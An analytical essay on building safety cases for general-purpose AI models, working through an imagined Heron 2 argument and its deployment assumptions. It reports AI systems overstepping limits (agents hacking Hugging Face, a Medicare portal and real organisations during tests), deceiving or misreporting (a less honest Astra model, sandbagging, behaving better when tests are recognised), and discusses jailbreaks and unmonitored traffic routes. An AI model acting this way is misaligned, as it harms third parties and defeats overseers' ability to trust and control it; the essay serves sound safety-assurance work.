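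- The ODD lists the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, and guards enforce the limits that sensors can measure.
- For each listed condition, a goal states the failure rate, with test results beneath it, and the share of operation, with records from the town.
- An assumption states that conditions missing from the list make up no more than 0.1% of drives.

The last statement can be tested. If staff examine a random sample of 3,000 drives and every one fits the list, they can be 95% confident that unlisted conditions occur in less than about 0.1% of drives. Even if the vehicle failed every time in those conditions, they would add no more than 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate. If the failure rate in the listed conditions is also below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the total failure rate is below 0.2% with at least 90% confidence.

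This check depends on the staff's ability to recognise conditions that are not on the list. A reviewer who ticks "rain" for a drive through hail records an unlisted condition as a listed one. The company could reduce this risk by having two people classify the same drives separately and looking most closely at the drives on which they disagree.

The result also goes out of date. Burton writes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a perfect assurance argument "will never be possible during design time", and wants continuous monitoring in the field to catch mistaken assumptions about the environment. For the delivery company, this could mean repeating the sample every season and whenever it opens a new route. This requires a known town and a fixed task, and the developer of a general-purpose model has neither.

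## Which deployment assumptions does a safety argument for a general-purpose AI model need?

People use the same general-purpose model to write letters, audit accounts and search software for flaws, often through other companies' products built on it. A safety argument for the model has to state who will use it, how, where and with what safeguards. Many of these assumptions appear in published arguments, but often as claims or within the evidence.

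### What the published arguments take for granted

Researchers began publishing safety cases for frontier models, the most capable AI models, in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists 13 papers, sketches and company policies, and reports that none of this work had been formally peer reviewed. Many of the papers offer a template or sketch that a developer would have to fill in with evidence about a real model.

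The simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause the harm even with every safeguard switched off. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes this form, for a model that many people can use in an open-ended way. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked one out in detail for cyberattacks. They used Claims Arguments Evidence, a simpler notation than GSN, and proceeded in four steps:

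1. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, they describe particular dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. Their example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They start with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
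3. They choose test tasks to stand in for the real attack. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to find a hidden string of characters in a practice system.
4. They run the model on the tasks. The argument succeeds if the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Most steps in the template have a side-claim with suggested evidence, but Goemans and colleagues leave three side-claims as "an assumption unsupported by evidence". One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack, which is harmless because any attack that isn't conventional is novel. Another is that the tasks are adequate if the choice of tasks and the pass mark are adequate, but the time limit may matter too, since a model that fails in an hour might succeed in a week. The third is that a test can understate a model's ability for only two important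 reasons, careless testing and a model that underperforms on purpose. The second and third both assume that a list is complete, as SCSC's teaching example does for hazards.

Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so for these the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This part of the inability argument is a promise about how the company will act. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it: harm may come faster than the company can react, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

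Feakins and colleagues criticise the same part of the template because it puts evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument between them. GSN allows this layout, so it matters less than the mismatch between the evidence and the claim. The evidence is a monitoring plan, which describes what the company intends to do after a new kind of attack, while the claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one.

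An inability argument no longer works once the model can do the harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore describes another kind of safety case for models with dangerous capabilities, which relies on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a full example. Its imaginary assistant refuses harmful requests, and filters check every request and answer. The company also verifies users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, and pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards. A red team, paid for evading the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The company measures how long this takes and uses the result to estimate how many real attackers would give up.

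Much of this argument consists of claims that the test resembles the deployment. The harmful requests must represent what real attackers would ask, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use, and the red team must be more competent on average than the attackers. The model must behave in the test as it does in use. The company must also correct a dangerous deployment within a month and keep the safeguards in place. The risk calculation adds six numbered assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative".

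Companies have begun to adopt safety cases. In guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and leave out use by staff and customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.

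### One claim, drawn in words

Suppose a company offers a model called Heron 2 through the Heron API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The top goal of the GSN argument is "Heron 2, served through the Heron API, does not materially help novices mount serious cyberattacks". Five context elements define the goal's terms in the way Graydon recommends.

| Term | Meaning |
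|---|---|
| Heron 2 | The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), standing instructions and filters of release 2.3 |
| Heron API | Text in and text out, with a tool for running code that cannot reach the internet; customers cannot train the model further |
| Novice | A person with little or no security experience and less than $30,000 to spend |
| Serious cyberattack | An attack that stops a hospital, power or water service for a day or more |
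| Materially help | Raise a novice's results to those of a cybersecurity apprentice |

The definition of a novice comes from Clymer and colleagues, and the comparison with an apprentice from Goemans and colleagues.

Beneath the top goal is the strategy "Argument over the attack routes open to novices, according to whether Heron 2 can help without safeguards". Two goals carry it out:

- The inability goal is "Without safeguards, Heron 2 does not materially help novices with any listed route except exploiting known software flaws". Its evidence is the model's scores on test tasks.
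- The safeguards goal is "With safeguards, Heron 2 does not materially help novices exploit known software flaws". Its evidence is the red team's report.

Clymer and colleagues divide their argument the same way, claiming that the assistant adds serious risk along only one pathway and that the safeguards deal with that pathway.

The argument needs at least eight assumptions about deployment.

| Subject | Assumption | Attached to | Better handled as |
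|---|---|---|---|
| Version and tools | The API serves only the release and tools described | Top goal | A goal, supported by release records |
| Users | Novices can get only ordinary accounts, with all the filters on | Top goal | A duty on the company |
| Attack routes | The list contains every serious route open to novices | Strategy | A goal |
| Testing | Testers drew out the model's full ability | Inability goal | A goal with a stated margin |
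| Behaviour | Heron 2 behaves in use as it did in the tests | Strategy | A goal about test recognition, and a smaller assumption |
| Coverage | Filters and monitoring cover all traffic | Safeguards goal | A goal, and a duty on the company |
| Weights | Nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights | Safeguards goal | A goal in a separate security argument |
| Outside world | Attack tools, rival models and defences stay much as they were during the tests | Top goal | An assumption with an expiry date |

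The last column uses assumption elements only for statements that nobody can check before release. The company can check most of the statements in the table to a useful degree. It cannot check what the outside world will be like next year, so the statement about that remains an assumption.

### Version, tools and users

A context element can define "Heron 2" as release 2.3, but the company can still serve release 2.4, and evidence about one release may not apply to the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead with a task without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled its release less than a month after launching GPT-6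 Astra. If the company had relied on the earlier model's test results, it would have missed both problems.

Tools can change a model's abilities without any change to its weights. Goemans and colleagues note that a web browser, further training, or software that lets the model plan and act over many steps can greatly improve its performance on a task. The Heron argument excludes internet access and training by customers, so it will no longer apply to the service if the sales team starts to offer either one. Training by customers is the more worrying change, because a customer could train the model to stop refusing.

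The words "served through the Heron API" also exclude use by the company's own staff, who may use the model for weeks before release and with fewer filters. Similarly, the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that OpenAI has released externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

The users matter for their number as well as their skill. Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected harm in a year as

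R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) is the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The "uplift" from the model is R with the model minus R without it. Safeguards reduce R only by making an attack take longer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 novices a year make a serious attempt at an attack, of whom 50 would continue for 30 days and 10 would continue for 90. With an unguarded model, an attack takes 30 days and succeeds 2% of the time, so one a year succeeds. Safeguards that add 60 days leave only the 10 novices who would continue for 90 days, so 0.2 attacks a year succeed. If 0.05 a year would succeed without any model, the uplift is 0.15 attacks a year, which is within a company limit of 0.25.

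The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed. If news about the model doubles that number, 0.4 attacks a year succeed, and the uplift is 0.35. The company has then exceeded its limit even though its safeguards work as well as before, and a red team could not have detected the problem. The company could start from a deliberately high number of attempts, as Clymer and colleagues advise for doubtful figures, but someone still has to decide how high.

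### Did the testers draw out everything?

A model may fail a test that it would have passed if the testers had used better methods. Goemans and colleagues want testers to try different prompts, tools and further training until more effort brings little improvement, and want independent reviewers to read the records. They warn that this may not be enough, because other people may find better methods and keep them secret, and a government's hackers may have training data that the testers lack. They therefore suggest setting the pass mark conservatively.

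The company can turn this advice into a checkable statement. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the test tasks and Heron 2, with the best methods the testers could find, solves 14 out of 50, or 28%. The argument then needs only the statement that no method available while the release is in service will add 12 points or more. It doesn't need the stronger claim that 28% is the model's full ability, which nobody can show.

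Some of that margin has to allow for chance. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, a model that would solve 38% of all possible tasks solves 14 or fewer of the 50 about one time in ten. The rest shrinks as methods improve. If better methods add two points a month to the score, the whole margin is gone in six months, so the company should plan to test again well before then.

Automated tasks also measure only part of the claim. In a human uplift experiment, researchers compare the results of novices who do the tasks with the model to those of people who do them without it. This is closer to the claim in the top goal, but it is expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals. Goemans and colleagues recommend automated tests as well, because someone with technical skill could build an agent from the model that does better than they would by chatting with the model.

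### Does the model behave in use as in tests?

A model that can tell it is being tested could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only when it detects a test. The published arguments address this by citing the limits of models at the time, so the evidence has to be renewed for each new model. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues wrote that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing.

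Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably score higher. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific blocking thresholds.

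A safety measure can also look better than it is when models recognise that they are being tested. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers also found that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

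A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, m the rate of misbehaviour in tests it does not recognise, and suppose that it never misbehaves in tests it does recognise. The measured rate is then

T = (1 − r) · m

so the rate in unrecognised tests is T / (1 − r). If the model behaves in real use as it does in those tests, a measured rate of 1% means a real rate of 2% when the model recognises half the tests, and 10% when it recognises nine in ten.

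A record with no failures weakens in the same way, because only the unrecognised tests are evidence. The 3/n rule gives these limits for 3,000 clean tests:

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | Limit on the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |

The company could therefore replace "Heron 2 behaves in use as it did in the tests" with a goal that the model recognises no more than half of the tests. Evidence for this goal is hard to get. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but the model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The argument would still need a smaller assumption, that the testers' count of recognised tests is not far too low.

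A model's behaviour can also differ between testing and deployment without the model recognising that it is being tested, through the same distribution shift that affects road sign systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted, and tests that end early miss anything it does later.

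### Filters, traffic and stolen weights

The safeguards goal depends on every request passing through the filters. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored its frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal uses with tools. The assumption that all traffic was monitored would therefore have been false for OpenAI.

If monitoring covers 98% of traffic, an ordinary customer has a 2% chance of going unmonitored, but an attacker who discovers that one reseller's traffic isn't monitored can send every request that way. The claim about coverage therefore has to list the routes to the model, including resellers, older versions of the interface and accounts with special privacy terms, and show that each has the filters, not just give a percentage of total traffic.

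Monitoring takes extra computing, which gives companies a reason to leave gaps in it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. At that stage, OpenAI required it for all use of its Astra models with tools, and for training and tests that involved tools in models above a certain capability. OpenAI reasonably adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk, so a safety argument must specify which safeguards it relies on.

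The response to a failed safeguard also needs a time limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets an unrestricted answer to any question. With their example figures, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a response within one month was fast enough. Their formulas concern making a dangerous pathogen, which may take a novice months. In the Heron example, an attack takes 30 days with help from an unguarded model, so a response after a month may be too late to stop people who began on the day the jailbreak appeared. Many cyberattacks develop quickly, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.

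Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without filters and the company could not switch it off. Yet the top goal would still be true as worded, since it covers only Heron 2 "served through the Heron API". The wider safety case needs a separate goal that the weights are secure, or the narrow wording will hide the largest danger. The theft would also weaken the safeguards goal, because the thief could use the private copy to search for jailbreaks without risking a ban and then try them on the API.

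Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take a model offline once its weights are published, since people can copy and redistribute it. A safety argument for publishing the weights has to cover every tool and every kind of further training that anyone may use with the model, and it cannot rely on monitoring, account bans or an emergency shutdown.

### The outside world

Heron 2 may become more dangerous even if the company changes nothing. Somebody may publish a free program that lets any model plan an attack in several steps. Another company may release a model that writes good jailbreaks for Heron 2, or a flaw may appear in software that thousands of hospitals use. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to track such changes with help from government agencies and networks that share information about threats, and to revise the safety case when a change is significant.

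The outside world also matters because "help" is defined as uplift, which is measured by comparing a novice who has the model with one who doesn't. As free models improve, the novice without Heron 2 becomes more capable, so the measured uplift shrinks. In the earlier example, 0.05 attacks a year succeeded without the model. If free alternatives raise this to 0.3, Heron 2 adds only 0.1 even with twice as many attempts, and is within the limit again.

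That result correctly describes what Heron 2 adds. But if every developer reasons this way, each can show that its own model adds little to what other models already provide, while the total number of attacks rises. A safety case that uses uplift should therefore state the date and contents of the baseline, and report the total risk as well as the increase over the baseline.

### How an inability argument expires

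OpenAI's Astra models show how quickly an inability argument can fail. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework for preparing for severe risks. In the 2025 version, a model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level.

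Suppose the company had been preparing an argument like Heron's for Astra. The inability goal concerns novices and the Critical level concerns what the model can do by itself, but a novice with access to a model that can break into well-defended systems on its own only has to ask it to. The inability goal therefore fails for nearly every route, and the rest of the argument depends on the safeguards goal and the assumptions about traffic, accounts, weights and response times.

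In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the inability goal would have become unsupported on 7 August, 25 days before the announcement. An inability argument has to show that the model cannot do something, so a finding that it "might have critical capabilities" is enough to defeat the argument. The goal would have stayed unsupported even if later tests had been inconclusive. OpenAI did act on the "might have" finding, extending its monitoring to all Astra use with tools and keeping many Astra tasks on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems.

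A model's safety argument can also become invalid after release, even if the model doesn't change. The Heron company could list the likely causes in the safety case beforehand, with a response to each.

| Event | What it undermines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The company changes the weights, instructions or filters | All evidence about release 2.3 | Repeat every test that the change could affect |
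| A new tool adds 12 points to the test score | The inability goal | Extend the safeguards to the routes it opens |
| A universal jailbreak appears | The safeguards goal | Restrict access within days, then repair the filters |
| Someone steals the weights | The company's ability to respond at all | Warn the authorities and likely targets |
| A rival releases a much stronger model | The baseline, and the assumption about the outside world | Recalculate the uplift and the total risk |
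| Six months pass | The margin in the test scores | Test again with the newest methods |

The check in the last row falls due whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, like a scheduled aircraft inspection for hidden faults.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed their own trigger, under which companies would show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI favours setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

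A perplexity limit could detect a new and more capable model, but it wouldn't detect Heron 2's 12-point gain from a better set of tools, because the model would predict text exactly as well as before. The other evaluations would have to detect that gain, and someone would have to run them after release.

### The model, or each system built on it?

The Heron argument covers a model and its interface. Some safety engineers doubt that anyone should argue about safety at that level, because the press in SCSC's example was safe only within a particular plant.

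*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The GSN structure, developed at the University of York, has an ethics module at the top, supported by a module on the safety of each system in its setting. Each system has modules beneath it for the models it contains. A model trained for one purpose, such as detecting pedestrians, gets an AMLAS-style argument. A general-purpose model gets a module whose top goal is "GPAI capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes", where GPAI means general-purpose AI. For each capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that some control reduces the risk.

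They object to arguing only about the model because capability definitions often include unstated facts about society. They discuss a threshold for models that help a non-expert develop a biological weapon. Harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and the resources to act on the answer, so they conclude that the model "does not, on its own, have the capability of producing harm". The Heron claim also depends on facts about society, because "novices" and "serious cyberattacks" describe people and targets, and red team tests of the model reveal little about either.

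One reason to argue about the model itself is that the same model may be inside thousands of products. If it can find flaws in hospital software, the danger is the same whichever product an attacker uses. A separate safety case for each product would repeat the same work or, more likely, leave it out. Habli and colleagues largely accept this. They compare a dangerous capability to a common cause failure, a fault that defeats two redundant channels at once, and they call capability assurance "essential". They want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not, for example, hide its behaviour during tests, without calling the model safe or unsafe. People would assess the safety risk once they knew the setting.

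The remaining disagreement is about how much a good result for the model proves. Feakins, Habli and colleagues think the frontier literature expects too much of it. They object that most of its safety cases justify release by testing a finished model, whereas engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free tests are only part of their argument. They add that researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to the record of safety cases in other industries. That justification holds only if the methods behind the record carry over to AI.

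The top goal in their GSN example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example covers two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument rests on controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on different models, so the example outlines a safety case but does not show that one would succeed.

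Applying their criticism would improve the Heron argument. If the company had removed detailed hacking instructions from the training data, the safeguards would have less to hold back, and a gap in the filters would do less damage. But the argument would still need its deployment assumptions, because evidence of careful development does not show which accounts have weaker filters or whether a reseller's traffic goes unmonitored. Careful development can also produce a bad result, and testing before release showed OpenAI how GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse.

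The assumptions of use that chip makers give car makers suggest a way to combine the two kinds of argument. The Heron company could publish its top goal in a GSN module, together with the definitions and assumptions in scope. Suppose another company then builds a programming assistant on the API and adds a web browser. The definition of the API includes a code tool that cannot reach the internet, so the Heron argument does not cover the new product. The second company would have to remove the browser, ask the Heron company to repeat its tests with one, or produce its own evidence about using the model with a browser.

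Each level can support different claims. The Heron company is better placed to argue that its model gives novices little help with cyberattacks, because it holds the unfiltered model and sees attempts across many products. A hospital that uses Heron 2 to summarise patient records is better placed to argue that doctors will notice a wrong dose, because that depends on the ward. A claim that the programming assistant will not delete a customer's files needs arguments from both levels.

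A chip stays the same after the car maker buys it, but the Heron company may replace the model behind its API while the products that use it continue to run. Each replacement could invalidate arguments in thousands of other companies' safety cases, including those whose authors do not know the model has changed. The company would therefore also need to promise, in the published interface, to keep each release available for a stated time and to announce any change to its weights, instructions or filters.

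## Who could check those assumptions once a general-purpose model is in use?

The company behind Heron 2, the imaginary model in the earlier example, relies on eight assumptions about deployment. It can check most of them as long as requests pass through its own computers. A business that builds a product on Heron 2 can check only its own product and customers, and outside auditors can check only what the company gives them access to. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can check many of the assumptions.

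| Assumption | The developer | A business building on the model | An outside auditor | What may stay unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and tools | Yes, from release records | Yes, for its own product | Yes, with the records | Tools that customers connect themselves |
| Users | Partly, by checking identities | Yes, for its own customers | Partly, by applying with false papers | People who borrow a genuine account |
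| Attack routes | Partly | No | Partly, by searching again | Routes nobody has thought of |
| Testing | Partly, by testing again | No | Partly, with the unfiltered model | Methods that others keep secret |
| Behaviour | Partly, by comparing logs with tests | Yes, for its own product | Partly, with a sample of logs | Requests that nobody records |
| Coverage | Yes, on routes it knows | Its own traffic only | Yes, by sending test requests | Routes missing from the list |
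| Weights | Partly, by looking for signs of theft | No | Partly, by attacking the defences | A theft that leaves no trace |
| Outside world | Partly | No | Partly, with government help | Next year |

The release records show which version the company served, but not what a customer has connected to it. The Heron API has no web browser, but a customer can write a short program that fetches a web page, sends the text to Heron 2 and acts on the reply. The company's logs would show only that somebody was sending a lot of text. The customer knows about the program, so the company has to ask, and its contract has to require a truthful answer.

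The company knows even less about people who use Heron 2 through another firm's product. It may see one bank's account that 50,000 people use, and only the bank can identify them.

An auditor is better placed than the company to look for attack routes missing from the company's list, because the auditor did not write it. An auditor is also better placed to check the test scores, if given the model without its filters and enough time to try new methods.

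Logs let the company compare behaviour in use with behaviour in tests. Suppose Heron 2 took an action without permission in one test session out of 1,000. If reviewers read 2,000 real sessions, they should find about two such actions. If they find ten, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the tests understated the problem.

To check coverage, an auditor can try every route to the model with a harmless request that the filters should block. If the company has 200 resellers and one of them has no filters, an auditor who tries 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Trying all 200 takes little work, since each trial is one request.

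### Four ways to supply a model

How much anyone can check also depends on how people reach the model.

| Way of supplying the model | What the developer sees | Who else could check | What the developer can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own interface, with logs | Every request, until it deletes the logs | An auditor, with permission | Change the filters, close accounts, withdraw the model |
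| Its own interface, keeping no data | Each request as it passes | The customer, from its own records | The same, without being able to look back |
| Resale through a cloud platform | Often only totals | The cloud company | Ask the cloud company to act |
| Published weights | Nothing | Whoever runs the copy | Nothing about existing copies |

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, want the developer to keep none of their data. Filters can still check each request as it arrives, and a counter can record how many they block. But the developer cannot search past requests for a newly discovered trick. It will also struggle to detect an attacker who splits a job into 50 harmless-looking requests over several weeks. A compromise is to keep a running risk score for each account and delete the text of the requests.

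Some customers use a model through another company's cloud platform. Amazon, which resells models from several developers through its Bedrock service, has told customers that it does not share their prompts with those developers. The developers therefore have to trust Amazon to run the filters and investigate what they catch. In its 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledges that it can monitor third-party use much less than use by its own staff, and that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder.

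When a model's weights are published, a business that runs a copy can still check its own use. The developer can check only public traces, such as malware or forum posts that mention the model. A licence can forbid cyberattacks, but the developer cannot inspect the computers that run the copies.

### What usage studies reveal

Developers have used their logs to study what people do with their models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify a sample of messages so that no researcher needed to read them. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. A safety argument from mid-2024 that assumed about half of messages were for work would have been out of date a year later, even if the model had not changed.

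Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 compared use of the same family of models through its chat website and its API. People handed over a whole task, instead of working through it with the model, in about half of the website conversations. Among business customers using the API, the figure was 77%. The assumption that a person reads each answer before acting on it is therefore much weaker for the API. Computing and mathematics tasks made up 36% of use on Anthropic's website, whereas programming made up only about 4% of ChatGPT messages. The two companies defined their categories differently, but that probably does not explain such a large gap, so one developer's logs are a poor guide to how another's users behave.

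These studies can correct assumptions about ordinary use, but they are much less useful for assumptions about attackers. The ChatGPT study covered only consumer accounts and left out people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. It also left out accounts that OpenAI had banned, which are likely to include attackers.

Attackers are also rare. Suppose that 100 novices a year seriously attempt an attack, that each has 200 conversations with the model, and that the model handles 10 billion conversations a year. Then one conversation in every 500,000 comes from these attackers. A random sample of a million would contain about two of their conversations, and a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would raise about 1,000 false alarms. So the company has to search all its traffic and combine the evidence from each account.

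Logs also stop at the reply, so the developer cannot see whether a doctor noticed a wrong dose in a summary.

### Three false conditions in 2026

In three cases in 2026, a condition failed that a developer or a government was relying on to contain an AI agent.

| Case | Condition assumed | How long it was false | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | The test machines had no internet access | From April at the latest until 23 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident |
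| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Agents could not reach one another or the internet | Contact from 12 May and internet access from 26 May, until the response that began on 19 July | An OpenAI team noticed part of it in May; Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| The Australian Medicare portal | An agent would take no for an answer | 18 June; the government learned of it on 10 September | OpenAI, in a review after the Hugging Face attack |

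Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first case. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access open. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

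Anthropic already had the records it needed. It started reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, found the first signs that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. A small audit would probably have missed them. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six runs involved, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Checking whether the test machines could connect to the internet would have been far quicker than reading the runs to see what the models did with the connection.

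Anthropic points out that these models ran without the safeguards on its public products, which it believes would have blocked the behaviour. When there were signs that a target was real, one model stopped, one convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and the oldest carried on. This does not justify assuming in a safety case that a model will stop when it realises its mistake, and Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents.

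The second case was harder to see, but people at OpenAI had more warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May a team noticed agents leaving messages for one another, as well as some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to cut off contact between the agents, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained contact and internet access, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

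OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

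OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. In their 91-page report, they could examine how the agents had worked together, but not the late May observation or why nobody acted on it.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent was doing ordinary research on public medical spending when the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent bypassed the block and obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian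 government health portal* (2026), the government's own systems did not detect the intrusion, and the government learned of it 84 days later, when OpenAI told it. The government may have contributed to the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages reveal delays in Canberra.

None of these cases involved an ordinary customer misusing a public product, so they don't show how often failures happen in normal use. But in two of them the developer controlled the test conditions and held the records, so checking was about as easy as it can be. A developer has less information when the model runs inside another company's software.

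### A risk argument that outsiders reviewed

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are the closest published example of a developer arguing from stated conditions and letting outsiders examine the argument. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the company's models as of summer 2025. According to the post *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, this was the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case for a model".

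The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a table of "load-bearing" claims, each with an event that would undermine it. Some of these events are easy to check, such as the company deploying a model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing, or training a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one.

Checking other assumptions depends on information reaching Anthropic. The report assumes that no major government relies so heavily on Claude that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. This assumption would be undermined if Anthropic gained "credible evidence" that a government using Claude relied this heavily on any language model. Without such evidence, the assumption stands even if it is false.

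METR had already reviewed the pilot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the full text of the report, including five passages that the public version omits, along with a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It could also draw on its own tests of the model. The review does not list customers' logs among the evidence that Anthropic shared.

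| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe that the model's misaligned actions substantially enable is very low but not negligible | Agree | Several supporting claims need more analysis |
| Tests found no evidence that the model has dangerous goals | Agree | The tests may not be sensitive enough |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | The model may recognise the tests |
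| The conclusion also covers similar future models | Mostly agree | A condition is missing |

The missing condition, which the pilot report had included, was that no major AI developer other than Anthropic uses Claude at scale, since another developer's safeguards might be weaker. Anthropic could check this condition against its customer list, although a developer that bought access through a cloud platform might not appear there.

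METR also found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

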